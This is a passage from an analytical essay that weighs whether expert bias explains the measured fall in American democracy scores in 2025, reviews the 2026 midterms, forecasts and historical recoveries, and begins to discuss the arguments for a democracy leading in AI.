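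Knutsen and colleagues also dispute the distinction between objective and subjective indicators. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, pairs of coders assessed the same cases on questions that were meant to be factual. They agreed 83% of the time on average, ranging from 58% to 98% depending on the question.

Facts that are easy to record can also be poor measures of democracy. The twelve-indicator index gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017 because China's constitution had term limits and data existed for only four of the indicators, all easy to satisfy. Turkey's best score came in 1980, the year of a military coup. Missing data added to the problem, since countries with missing indicators were more likely to be declining on V-Dem's index.

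In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng reply to their critics by repeating that they never meant the index to rate individual countries. They add that many of the gaps come from dictatorships that hold no elections, and that V-Dem's own codebook separates factual variables from expert-coded ones, which is much the same distinction as their own under other names.

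Little and Meng's critics did not dispute that electoral competition had held steady worldwide, and none of the tests directly measured whether experts' standards had changed over time. If there has been a large global decline, it is still unclear why the leaders responsible are not staying in power longer. Little and Meng suggest that voters may be punishing them, but that would be a sign of resilience as much as of decline.

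### Predicting expert scores from facts

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues use countable facts more carefully in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They trained a machine-learning model on the years before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding, to predict each index's scores from 26 observable features, such as turnover in office, suffrage and the seat shares of the largest parties. They then applied the model to data from 2000 to 2022 to estimate the scores that raters would have given if they had kept their old standards.

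The world average on V-Dem's EDI fell by 0.037, from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022. The average predicted from factual data fell by 0.011, from a peak of 0.553 in 2017 to 0.542 in 2022. Weitzel and colleagues, who include one of V-Dem's principal investigators, conclude that stasis describes the world better than backsliding does.

The gap was much wider for Freedom House. Its average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.586 in 2005 to 0.526 in 2022, while the model predicted a rise to 0.641. Weitzel and colleagues suspect this is because Freedom House reworded several questions and increased its team from 14 analysts to 23 around 2006. They doubt that its scores reliably track change over time. This weakens comparisons between recent American scores and those from 2005 or earlier, but changes made around 2006 cannot explain the points that the United States lost in 2025.

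V-Dem's experts saw a much worse trend than the model estimated in countries including Hungary, Turkey and India. The experts may have been too pessimistic, or they may have noticed things that election data don't capture. Most of the model's 26 features concern elections, so if a government silences the press, the model's estimate changes only when the next election result favors the government. Weitzel and colleagues reply that pressure on the media may not matter much if it never affects an election, but that test is too strict for anyone who values a free press for its own sake.

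### Whether the most engaged experts are the gloomiest

Bias could also enter if people who are alarmed about democracy are more eager to rate it. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues checked this with data from Bright Line Watch, the group that most of them belong to. They acknowledge that "if there is a problem here, we might be a part of it".

Political scientists who had answered many of the group's surveys rated American democracy no lower than those who had answered one or two. In October 2022, experts who tweeted about American democracy at least weekly gave it an average rating of 66. The average was 68 among Twitter users who tweeted about it less often or not at all, and 65 among experts who did not use Twitter. These results do not suggest that heavy exposure to alarming commentary makes experts more pessimistic.

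In the summer of 2023, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues asked 544 experts about V-Dem. Forty-four had coded for it, and another 16 had declined an invitation. On average, the invited experts rated 12 of 13 countries as more democratic than the others did. Experts who had coded for V-Dem or were willing to do so rated all 13 higher than unwilling experts did, and the difference was statistically significant for the United States. V-Dem therefore does not seem to attract the more pessimistic experts. But the survey compared political scientists only with each other, so it could not detect a change of mood across the whole profession.

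Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared experts' ratings of American democracy with the public's. From 2017 to 2023, experts rated it about ten points higher than the public did, and the gap did not shrink. They took this as a sign that experts were not becoming more pessimistic relative to the public.

The same comparison is less reassuring for April 2025, when the experts' average was 53 and the public's was 49, so most of the gap had closed. This does not establish that the experts are biased, because the public average combines two parties whose ratings usually move in opposite directions when the White House changes hands. Those movements largely cancel out, so the average would have moved little whatever Trump did.

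### The study of 334 V-Dem experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. In 2024 they added a short voluntary survey to V-Dem's annual questionnaire, and 334 experts answered, about 20% of those eligible. They took comments on the design from Little and Meng and registered most of their analyses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. Several of them help run V-Dem, so they had a stake in the outcome.

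Experts answered four survey questions. They rated how democracy had changed over the past decade, both worldwide and in their own country, and how restaurant quality in their country had changed over the same period. They also predicted how global democracy would change over the next decade. Each question had five possible answers, from a substantial decline to a substantial increase, which Marquardt and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

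Of the experts who answered, 88% thought that global democracy had declined and 68% expected it to decline further. Those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country. This would happen if Little and Meng are right, but it could also happen if experts judge the world by the country they know best.

An experiment tested whether experts' pessimism about global trends lowers their ratings of their own country. About half of the experts answered the question about past global trends first, so that it was on their minds when they rated their own country. If pessimism has this effect, this group should have given lower ratings.

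| Question about the expert's own country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Trend in restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect on assessments of democracy was not statistically significant, but the effect on assessments of restaurants was. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep general pessimism from affecting their judgments about the subject they know. The data do not quite support this, because the two effects did not differ significantly.

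The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. With this sample, it had an 87% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10, but only a 34% chance of detecting one of 0.05. The prompt was also weak, because experts who have read about backsliding for years learn nothing new from a question about it.

Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' opinions with their V-Dem ratings for 2012 and 2023 on the questions that make up the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), allowing for differences between countries and between questions. The change in ratings between the two years was more positive for experts with the most optimistic view of past global trends than for those with the most pessimistic view, by 0.09 of a question's full scale. The difference was 0.16 for views of the expert's own country. Experts' ratings therefore followed their view of their own country more closely than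 their view of the world.

In a simulation, experts as pessimistic as the real ones produced a median change of −0.03, and equally optimistic experts produced +0.04. Marquardt and colleagues call this gap roughly 3% of the scale because they use the range of possible changes, from −1 to +1. The question's own scale is half as long, so the gap is 7% of it, or a little over a quarter of a level on a question with answers from 0 to 4.

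The average change that these experts recorded on these questions was only −0.03. The estimated association of 0.09 between their views of the world and their ratings implies that a group with neutral views would have recorded ratings about 0.03 higher, enough to cancel the average decline. That would be true only if pessimism about the world caused the whole association, and the experiment gives little reason to believe that it did. Still, the study does not rule out expert bias as the explanation for a small global decline. It provides much stronger evidence that bias does not explain a large decline in one country.

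The survey took place before Trump's second term and questioned the experts only once, so it cannot show whether bias had grown. It tested whether pessimism about the world affects experts' ratings of a country, but it did not measure whether American experts' dislike of a president affects their ratings of the United States.

### What it would mean to measure democracy objectively

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "objective". In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025), the philosopher Sharon Crasnow writes that people may mean that the rater is detached, that the procedure is reliable, or that the result correctly represents what is being measured. Little and Meng start from doubts about the raters' detachment, while V-Dem's checks on its experts improve the procedure. Neither settles whether an index measures democracy correctly, because people disagree about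 what democracy is.

Crasnow compares measuring democracy with the history of measuring temperature. Scientists began with the unreliable sensation of heat, built crude instruments, and used the results to improve both the instruments and their concept of temperature. She proposes that a measure of democracy counts as objective when its use coheres with scientific practice, and that researchers can improve it in the same gradual way.

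Counting facts is not enough, because an index that gives China full marks is wrong even if its makers recorded the facts accurately. Checking that results are coherent offers less protection against a bias that most of a profession shares, since researchers with the same outlook may find one another's results coherent.

### Why the American case is different

The debate over global decline concerns an average change of a few hundredths of a point. The American EDI fell by 0.10 in 2025 alone, nearly three times the fall in the world average between 2012 and 2022. One country can decline that much with little effect on the world average. Little and Meng calculate that if raters marked down ten countries by a fifth of the scale, the world average would fall by only 0.01.

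Their preferred indicators are also of almost no use for judging the United States in 2025. The president's party lost the White House in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so the country gets the best possible score on whether incumbents lose. There was no national election in 2025, term limits were still in the constitution, and opposition parties were still legal. All of this would have been true however much or little Trump respected the checks on his power.

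Trump dismissed watchdogs openly and published the executive orders that punished law firms, so the idea that autocrats now act too subtly for their actions to be counted also does not fit well. Raters could find out what had happened without special insight, but they had to judge how much it mattered.

A sudden change in raters' standards is also more plausible for one country than for 179, because the American experts were all watching the same president in the same months. Most of V-Dem's experts are academics, and the administration was putting pressure on American universities, so some of the experts rating the government probably worked for institutions it had threatened. They were not detached, though they may have understood the pressure better than outsiders did.

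### The charge of partisan slant

The White House called V-Dem "blatantly biased" without offering evidence. A conservative critic can build a much stronger case from published research.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that American university teachers lean overwhelmingly Democratic, and think their own sample of expert raters probably does too. Bright Line Watch regularly asks experts and the public whether the country meets 30 democratic principles. The correlation between experts' and Democrats' answers stayed at about 0.80 from 2017 to 2023. The correlation between experts' and Republicans' answers started lower, fell from late 2019 and again after the 2020 election, and partly recovered in late 2022. Experts' overall ratings also rose after Joe Biden took office and fell after Trump returned, as Democrats' ratings did.

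Another argument for bias is that V-Dem's index counts weaker checks on a president as a loss of democracy. Conservatives such as Smith, who defended the Supreme Court's ruling on the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, think officials should answer to the president voters elected. On this view, part of the measured decline reflects a constitutional disagreement.

Critics can also point to scores that are hard to believe. Polity lowered the American score after the 2016 election, and Little and Meng find the new score implausible because it is below the country's scores from when southern states enforced racial segregation and from before women could vote.

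The argument about presidential power is a good reason to dispute what V-Dem's score means, but it does not show that the checks stayed strong. The argument about Polity is sound, but it applies only to Polity. The evidence that experts agree with Democrats is harder to interpret. The two groups may share a bias, or Democrats may have been closer to the truth on some of the questions. Much of the split after 2020 arose because Republicans lost confidence that elections were free of fraud, while experts correctly remained confident.

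V-Dem's scores for the United States provide evidence both for and against expert bias. The score for legislative constraints fell far more in 2025 than the scores for judicial constraints and freedom of association, which is evidence against bias because raters who simply wanted to punish Trump would have marked everything down. But the rating for freedom from political killings also fell, and no cited event from 2025 clearly explains why, so raters seem to have let a general impression affect their answers to a specific question. The fall of 0.04 in 2024, when a Democrat was president, is only weak evidence against a partisan slant, because the Democracy Report links it to Trump's campaign.

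The clearest evidence that experts' political outlook affects their ratings comes from the Bright Line Watch survey of legal experts in early 2026. The few legal conservatives in the survey saw no decline in the rule of law, although the sample as a whole did. A more conservative group of raters would therefore probably have recorded a smaller decline. But it might still have recorded one, since most of those conservatives thought Trump's second term was a greater threat than his first.

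### A record of forecasting too much bad news

Forecasts have an advantage over ratings because they can be checked against later events. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, which Little, one of the two authors who began the debate, wrote with Bright Line Watch, covers 69 negative events that political scientists had been asked to forecast, such as a dispute over election results in which more than ten people die. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them happened. Forecasts in the October 2024 survey were the least accurate, averaging 44% when 11% of the events happened.

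Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic group and the most accurate, though they still overestimated the risk by almost 20 percentage points. Experts were most useful when they agreed that something was very likely. Of the 16 events with a median forecast above 75%, 13 happened, compared with only one of the 40 events with a median below 50%.

The forecasting errors are relevant to the ratings because the quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest made forecasts barely better than chance. The average rating across all the surveys was 65, compared with 70 among experts whose forecasts were neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic. According to Little, this suggests that pessimism could affect widely used democracy scores if it has become more common.

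A gap of five points is a useful guide to the size of the bias, although forecasting events is a different task from describing them. The gap mostly affects the level of the rating, because the experts were already too pessimistic in 2024, and a bias present both before and after Trump's return cannot explain why the rating fell in between.

But if all five points of bias had appeared only after he returned, they would account for about a third of the rating's 14-point fall between November 2024 and April 2025. By the turn of the year the rating was nine points below its 2024 level, and the bias would account for more than half of that gap.

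### What countable facts can confirm

Some of what V-Dem's experts rated in 2025 left a record that anyone can check.

| Part of the score | Change | Facts that people can count or look up | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | 0.86 to 0.61 (2024 to 2025) | 17 inspectors general dismissed; first "pocket rescission" in about 50 years | Whether Congress still investigates the executive in practice |
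| Judicial constraints | 0.90 to 0.84 (2024 to 2025) | Court findings that the government broke the law or ignored an order | How independent the Supreme Court is |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 to 0.73 (2023 to 2025) | Recorded assaults on journalists more than doubled, to 188 | Whether the media have become afraid to criticise |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 to 0.82 (2023 to 2025) | At least 32 deaths in immigration custody | How impartially officials apply the law |
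| Freedom of association | 0.94 to 0.91 (2024 to 2025) | About 2,700 rallies against Trump on one day | Whether civil society groups feel threatened |

The factual evidence is strongest for checks on the executive. A federal judge found the dismissals of inspectors general unlawful, and a conservative rater would have to record the same number of dismissals as a liberal one. The evidence is weaker for expression, because assaults on journalists can rise when there are more protests to cover, and officials do not commit all of them. Deaths in custody depend partly on how many people the government detains.

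The facts support a fall in the score, but no count can show how large it should be, so its size depends on expert judgment. For example, 17 dismissals do not establish that the rating for executive oversight belonged at 1.4 out of 4 in 2025 rather than 2.4.

By a rough estimate from V-Dem's formula, about a third of the American decline has this firmer support. The falls V-Dem recorded in legislative and judicial constraints would alone have lowered the LDI by about 0.06. About half of the decline comes from the EDI, where almost all of the change was in freedom of expression, the part that relies most heavily on raters' impressions.

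### How large the bias would have to be

V-Dem's 68% credible interval for the American LDI in 2025 runs from 0.51 to 0.62, or about 0.055 on either side of the midpoint. A bias shared by all the experts would have to reach 0.18, more than three times that distance, to explain the whole fall from 0.75 to 0.57. The interval does not cover shared errors, so this comparison shows how large the bias would have to be but not how likely it is. A bias of 0.055 would explain just under a third of the fall, and the remaining 0.125 or so would still be well above the fall of 0.08 in 2017.

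A much smaller shared bias, of only 0.02 to 0.03, would make the fall statistically less secure. It would reduce the cautious estimate of the fall from about 2.3 times its standard error to less than twice.

To cancel out the measured decline, expert bias would have to shift the ratings on individual questions by a large amount. Between 2023 and 2025, the rating for executive oversight fell by 1.8 levels on a scale from 0 to 4, and the rating for legislative investigations fell by 1.4. In the survey by Marquardt and colleagues, moving from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic view of the world was associated with a difference of less than 0.4 of a level. Pessimism of that size would explain at most about a quarter of these falls. Anger at a particular president could have a stronger effect, but none of the studies has measured it among V-Dem's American experts.

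If expert bias accounted for half of the recorded change in both the EDI and the component covering civil liberties and checks on the executive, the LDI would still have fallen by about 0.09. Bias would have to account for more than that to bring the decline within V-Dem's margin of error. For example, if it explained the entire fall in the EDI and half of the fall in the other component, a drop of about 0.05 would remain, which is within that margin.

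## Whether the decline is likely to continue

A second fall as steep as that of 2025 looks unlikely. Expert ratings rose slightly in 2026, and in November the opposition won both chambers of Congress in an election that ran smoothly. Recovery is much less certain, because many democracies that began to decline later broke down, and many of those that recovered declined again soon afterward.

### The result of the midterms

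The elections of November 3, 2026 were the first national vote since the American scores fell. Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by 259 to 173, according to a December 3 count that excludes three House seats (Robinson 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). They took nine Senate seats from Republicans, the most since 1958 (Hanson 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*). Two of the nine were in Texas and North Carolina, which Donald Trump carried in 2024 (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*).

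The result is evidence against the harshest descriptions of the American system. In July, 14% of the public told Bright Line Watch that voters could not remove the country's leaders. The result is weaker evidence against the label "competitive authoritarianism", because Levitsky and Way always allowed that the opposition can win under such a system. But the label also implies that the government has tilted the contest in its own favour, and the governing party's loss of both chambers suggests that it did not do this very effectively.

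A landslide is a poor test of whether elections are fair, though, because an unfair advantage of two or three points would change the result only in a close race.

### The run-up to the vote

The administration and its allies had sought several such advantages. After Texas redrew its congressional districts in 2025, many other states did the same or debated it. The Supreme Court then ruled in *Louisiana v. Callais* against a second majority-Black district in Louisiana and narrowed the scope of the Voting Rights Act. Bright Line Watch found that 85% of its experts considered the ruling a threat to democracy. People who object to drawing districts by race see it differently, but the ruling also made it easier to redraw districts for party advantage. *USA* (2026), published the day before the election by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, describes the playing field as tilted,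 partly for this reason.

Public approval of redrawing districts outside the normal ten-year cycle fell as voters saw more of it, from 30% in September 2025 to 20% in July 2026. Among Republicans, approval fell from 52% to 34%.

Congress did little to restrain the administration before the vote. Issue One, a political reform group, rated Congress in "critical condition" as a safeguard for elections in its *2026 election health check*, because most Republican members were working to advance the White House's election agenda. The group rated the courts stable but under stress.

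CIVICUS adds that the federal government collected voter data, ran error-prone citizenship checks, tried to restrict postal voting and withdrew support for election security. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that the administration also declined to invite the leading international election observation body. That decision removed evidence that raters of every political outlook could have used.

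### How the election was run

Before the 2026 midterms, the Trump administration threatened to prosecute election officials, send agents to polling places and seize voting machines, according to Fifield and Elkind (2026), in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*. Almost none of this happened on Election Day. Wang and Parks (2026), in *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference*, found no major disruptions from federal interference, and Huseman (2026), in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly*, describes the usual small glitches.

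Nobody knows why Trump's midterm threats came to so little. *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized* (Huseman 2026) lists three possible reasons: court rulings, election officials' preparations and margins too wide to dispute. If wide margins were the main reason, a close race in 2028 would be more vulnerable than if the courts and prepared officials were.

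The clearest attempt at interference came in Alaska, where the Republican senator Dan Sullivan faced the Democrat Mary Peltola. A retired teacher also named Dan Sullivan was on the ballot, and *The New York Times* reported that people tied to Peltola's campaign had helped recruit him, which she denies. The Justice Department sued to stop the state from certifying the result if the senator lost by fewer votes than his namesake received. *GOP’s Sullivan concedes Senate race after Alaska certifies Peltola’s win* (Hutzler, 2026) describes the suit more broadly, as an attempt to block certification if anyone but the senator won.

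A federal judge dismissed the suit on November 1, two days before the vote. Peltola then won by 12,561 votes, well above the 4,767 votes the namesake received, and the department dropped its appeal as moot. Because the court ruled before anyone knew the margin, the size of the Democratic victory cannot fully explain the quiet outcome. A criminal investigation into the race continues, and prosecutors have charged no one. The complaint about the second Sullivan had some basis, since a decoy candidate can mislead voters, but asking a court in advance to withhold certification from one side's winner was extraordinary.

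Sullivan conceded on November 24, the day after Alaska certified the result. Trump has been less clear about whether he accepts the midterm results. He said in October that he would respect them "if they're honest elections" and seemed to accept them on election night. Six days after the vote, he asked whether anybody really believed that the election had been honest, and blamed voting machines and large batches of early votes without giving evidence (Schneid 2026, *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results*).

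Few officials acted on such doubts. Republican members of the boards that check results refused to sign in six Colorado counties, but certification needs only a majority of each board, and the state certified its results on November 27. One of those who refused, David Brown of Boulder County, said he had no evidence of wrongdoing. Some Colorado board members had also refused in 2023 and 2024 (Hausmann, 2026, *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP*), so the refusals are not a sign of new decline.

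The Center for American Progress' *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics* (2026) draws the most hopeful conclusion, that the vote improved the chances of free and fair elections in 2028. That conclusion deserves some caution because the think tank is progressive and its side won. It is right that the subversion attempts failed, but raters have never agreed, since facing the question after January 6, 2021, on whether a failed attempt should count as erosion or as resilience.

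### What the new Congress can check

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democratic majorities will control its committees and can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and make officials testify under oath. They can also refuse to fund programmes, and the Senate can reject Trump's nominees for judgeships and senior posts by a simple majority. Before the vote, Bright Line Watch expected Democratic gains to make Congress resist the president more forcefully.

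Changing the law will be much harder. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Congress therefore cannot easily restore the job protections that the Supreme Court struck down, or reverse executive orders that Trump wants to keep. Removing an impeached president takes the same 67 votes in the Senate.

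Control over spending falls between these cases. Congress can write stricter conditions into budget bills that the president needs, but he can veto the bills, which may cause another shutdown. If he signs a budget and then withholds the money, as he did with foreign aid in 2025, Congress has to rely on the courts.

### What the vote will change in V-Dem's scores

V-Dem carries election scores forward between votes, so its spring 2027 release will contain the first new ratings of American elections since 2024. These ratings feed into the clean elections component of the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI). The table lists the indicators in that component and the direction the 2026 evidence suggests for each. The last column is a judgement, not a V-Dem forecast.

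| What experts rate | Evidence from 2026 | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of election authorities | Threats to prosecute officials; weaker job protection for leaders of independent agencies | Down |
| Capacity of election authorities | Few problems on the day, despite less federal support for security | Little change |
| Accuracy of the voter register | Error-prone federal citizenship checks | Slightly down |
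| Vote buying | No notable new evidence | Little change |
| Other irregularities | Small glitches | Little change |
| Government intimidation of the opposition | Criminal investigation of the Alaska race; armed agents questioning voters | Down |
| Other election violence | Harassment and threats against local officials | Unclear |
| Free and fair overall | Opposition victory, but redrawn districts | Little change |

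None of the eight indicators directly measures how fairly a state draws its districts. Experts who object to redistricting can account for it only in the overall rating, so the component may miss much of what they disliked most about these elections.

A modest decline in the clean elections score would have a limited effect on the American indices. If suffrage and elected officials score 1, the published American scores imply that clean elections stood at about 0.90 in 2025. A fall of 0.10 would lower the EDI by about 0.05 and the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) by about 0.04, roughly a fifth of the LDI's drop in 2025.

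The 2027 release will not show any effect of the new majorities in Congress, because it describes the country on December 31, 2026, when the old Congress is still in office. Better oversight could first appear in the spring 2028 release. If legislative constraints then returned from 0.61 to their 2024 level of 0.86, the LDI would rise by about 0.05, or about a quarter of what it lost in 2025. Assuming a full return is optimistic, because the score also covers watchdogs outside Congress, and the president can still dismiss many of those.

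The other parts of the index depend on events throughout 2026, which have been mixed. The Supreme Court's ruling on the firing of Rebecca Slaughter weakened independent agencies. But the Court upheld birthright citizenship, stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, and let states count postal ballots that arrive after election day if voters posted them in time. At least 74% of Bright Line Watch's experts rated each of these three rulings as a benefit to democracy.

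### What forecasters expected

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked what its experts' rating of American democracy, then 60 out of 100, would be at the end of the year. People on the prediction platform Metaculus expected 51, which would be the lowest on record. Two AI forecasting systems, Mantic and FutureSearch, each expected 56.

The forecast of 51 now looks too low. It would require a drop of nine points in five months, as large as the net decline between November 2024 and the survey of December 2025 to January 2026. The October survey found a partial rebound, and the election-day disruption that many people feared did not occur. The forecast of 56 is easier to defend, since Trump's attacks on the result could still lower experts' ratings. A post-election rating will show which forecast was closer. Earlier forecasts also proved too low in the winter of 2025–26, when the initial rating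 was 60.

Narrower predictions did better. In *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere* (Rakich 2026), published in October, specialists thought that federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result. Forecasters had also estimated the chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive Senate or governor's races would refuse to concede. The estimates were 17% on Metaculus, 14% among Bright Line Watch's experts after correcting for their tendency to expect too much bad news, and between 26% and 42% from three AI systems. So far the lower estimates look more accurate, since no major Republican had disputed the results by the end of election night and Sullivan later conceded.

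Bright Line Watch also follows a list of events that would signal erosion in 2025 and 2026. By the time of its July report, 11 of 37 had occurred:

- pardons or commutations for at least ten people affiliated with the president
- White House orders to target at least three prominent critics
- federal investigations of at least five leading universities
- an attempt to strip a naturalised citizen of citizenship for later conduct
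- Justice Department leaders overriding normal procedures to pursue an opponent
- the same leaders doing so to protect the president or his allies
- a court holding part of the executive branch in contempt
- murders or attempted murders of at least two judges or legislators
- new voting restrictions from Congress
- a federal contract worth over $100 million for a firm that had given $1 million to a group linked to Trump
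- a senior military leader joining an election campaign

The count is a crude measure because it gives every event the same weight. The last item refers to Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral who ran for the House less than six months after leaving active duty. Few people would consider that as serious as the use of prosecutors against opponents. Private individuals, not the government, carried out the attacks on judges and legislators.

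In its forecasts for 2027 and 2028, Metaculus gives eight of the eleven events at least a 75% chance of recurring, including the pardons, the targeting of critics and the contempt findings. It considers a more drastic break unlikely. The different groups of forecasters put the chance that the government will suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, at 4% to 11%. They disagree most about whether an official will tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order, which Metaculus puts at 45% and the experts and AI systems put at 11% to 24%. Together, these forecasts suggest that pressure on democracy will continue at about its present level.

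For the longer term, the experts tied their expectations to the next presidential election.

| Winner in 2028 | Expected expert rating in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Republican endorsed by Trump | 49 |
| Republican not endorsed by Trump | 67 |
| Democrat | 72 |

A rating of 49 would be the lowest since the surveys began in 2017, and 72 would be the highest. Most of the experts probably lean Democratic, which could explain the five-point gap between a Democrat and a Republican without Trump's support, but not easily the 18-point gap between the two Republicans. The experts evidently attribute the decline to one political movement and think much of it would reverse if that movement lost the presidency. They have tended to be too pessimistic, so the 49 in particular may be too low.

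### How past episodes ended

Two studies of V-Dem's historical data seem to give opposite answers about what usually happens once a democracy starts to decline. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) divides democratic resilience into two stages. A country can avoid autocratization altogether, or it can begin to autocratize but avert breakdown, meaning that it remains a democracy. Most democracies since 1900 did well at the first stage, but only about one in five of those that began to autocratize averted breakdown. Of the 59 episodes of autocratization in democracies since 1993, 36 (61%) had already ended in breakdown when the study appeared.

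In *When Autocratization Is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2025) define a U-turn as an episode of autocratization that is closely followed by, and linked to, a period of democratization. They found 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023. About 52% of all autocratization episodes became U-turns, and 73% of those in the last 30 years did. Nine in ten U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

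Both sets of figures can be right. A country that becomes an autocracy and returns to democracy a few years later counts as a breakdown in the first study and as a U-turn in the second. The second study also includes countries that were already autocracies, where no democracy could break down. The 73% figure is therefore weak evidence that a declining democracy will avoid a period of authoritarian rule, and better evidence that such a period often ends.

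Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) object in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that many of these recoveries do not last. By their count, about nine in ten recent recoveries failed to last five years. A relapse is not necessarily a breakdown, and a country can lose part of its recovery and still be far better off than at its low point. But their objection is a serious one against treating a single good election as a lasting recovery.

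Something similar has already happened in the United States. Its LDI partly recovered under Joe Biden, but the recovery lasted only three years and may have been too small to count formally as a U-turn.

### Poland since 2023

In Poland, an election stopped the decline but did not undo it. The Law and Justice party governed from 2015 and took control of the Constitutional Tribunal, the public broadcaster and the council that nominates judges. In October 2023, with turnout at about 74%, three opposition groups won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. Donald Tusk became prime minister that December.

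The new government could change ministers and policies at once, but the judges stayed. Courts were full of people appointed through the council that Law and Justice had remade, and removing them all would have looked much like what that party had done. Tusk also needed the president's signature on new laws. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if every member is present, which was 28 more than he had. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked much of the judicial reform. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom the same party supported, narrowly won the election to succeed him.

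Within days of taking office, the government replaced the managers of the public broadcaster without waiting for a new law, using its powers as the company's owner. Supporters saw this as ending the broadcaster's role as a party mouthpiece. Critics, including some who disliked Law and Justice, doubted that it was legal. When a government stretches the law to restore checks on power, it gives its opponents a precedent for stretching the law too.

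American political scientists rated Poland at 63 in the spring of 2025, ten points above their rating of the United States that April. By the five-year standard, Poland's recovery cannot count as lasting until late 2028, and the country must hold another parliamentary election before then, in 2027.

The American opposition is in a weaker position than Tusk was. He led the government but lacked the presidency, an office that in Poland can mainly block what the government does. Democrats have won the legislature, but Trump still runs the executive branch, where most of the changes of 2025 took place. However, American institutions have had less time to change than Poland's did under eight years of Law and Justice, and many of Trump's measures rest on orders that a successor could withdraw in a day.

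### How far these rates apply to the United States

The one-in-five figure does not show that American democracy has an 80% chance of breaking down. V-Dem's researchers record an episode only after the EDI has fallen by about 0.1, so the figure excludes declines that stopped earlier. The United States has only just reached that threshold. Many of the historical cases also began from a much lower level, or ended in a coup or a foreign invasion.

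The American EDI was 0.74 at the end of 2025, and a country usually needs about 0.5 to count as a democracy. If the EDI kept falling as fast as it did in 2025, it would reach 0.5 in two to three years. But the first year of a presidency may be a bad guide to the rest. In Trump's first term, most of the fall in the LDI came in 2017.

Boese, Edgell and colleagues found that strong judicial constraints and a long record of democracy are associated with resilience. Both favour the United States, where the score for judicial constraints was still 0.84 in 2025. Wealth is associated with avoiding a decline, but not with surviving one that has begun.

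The decline in the United States is hard to forecast mainly because no other country combines such wealth and such a long democratic history with so fast a fall under an elected president. If looser criteria produced five similar cases, and three of those countries had recovered, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate would run from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful. For the next two years, evidence about the United States itself is a better guide than any historical rate. The president still controls the executive branch and still disputes elections he loses, but the courts, the states and now Congress have the means to stop him and some recent experience of doing so.

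## What the scores imply for trusting a democracy that leads in AI

The restraints on an American president matter beyond the United States, because the main arguments for letting a democracy lead in AI assume that those restraints work. The scores partly support that assumption, since the United States is still far more democratic than China, its main rival in AI. But its restraints weakened quickly in 2025, and those that weakened most include the ones best placed to discover a secret misuse of AI.

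### The case for a democratic leader

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, because it will improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats already use. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, expands its AI capacity quickly and keeps the same resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He thinks this could at best lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when democracy seemed to have won the Cold War.

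In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares a lead of one to three years with the technological edge of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He warns that a dictator with such a lead could conquer other countries and make his rule permanent. Aschenbrenner also argues that a comfortable lead would let the United States and its allies slow down if their systems looked unsafe, but it would give any cautious country the same option, democratic or not.

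He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers a system that allows competition and can correct its mistakes. He does not claim that democracies have better values.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has the same goal but makes little use of this reasoning. Its introduction calls for "global dominance" in AI and justifies it by the economic and military benefits. The chapter on diplomacy, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, offers American AI to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Members would have to meet American security requirements but would not have to be democracies.

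The case for trusting a democratic leader therefore comes mostly from the essays, and it rests on three claims:

1. Democracies restrain the people who hold power in them.
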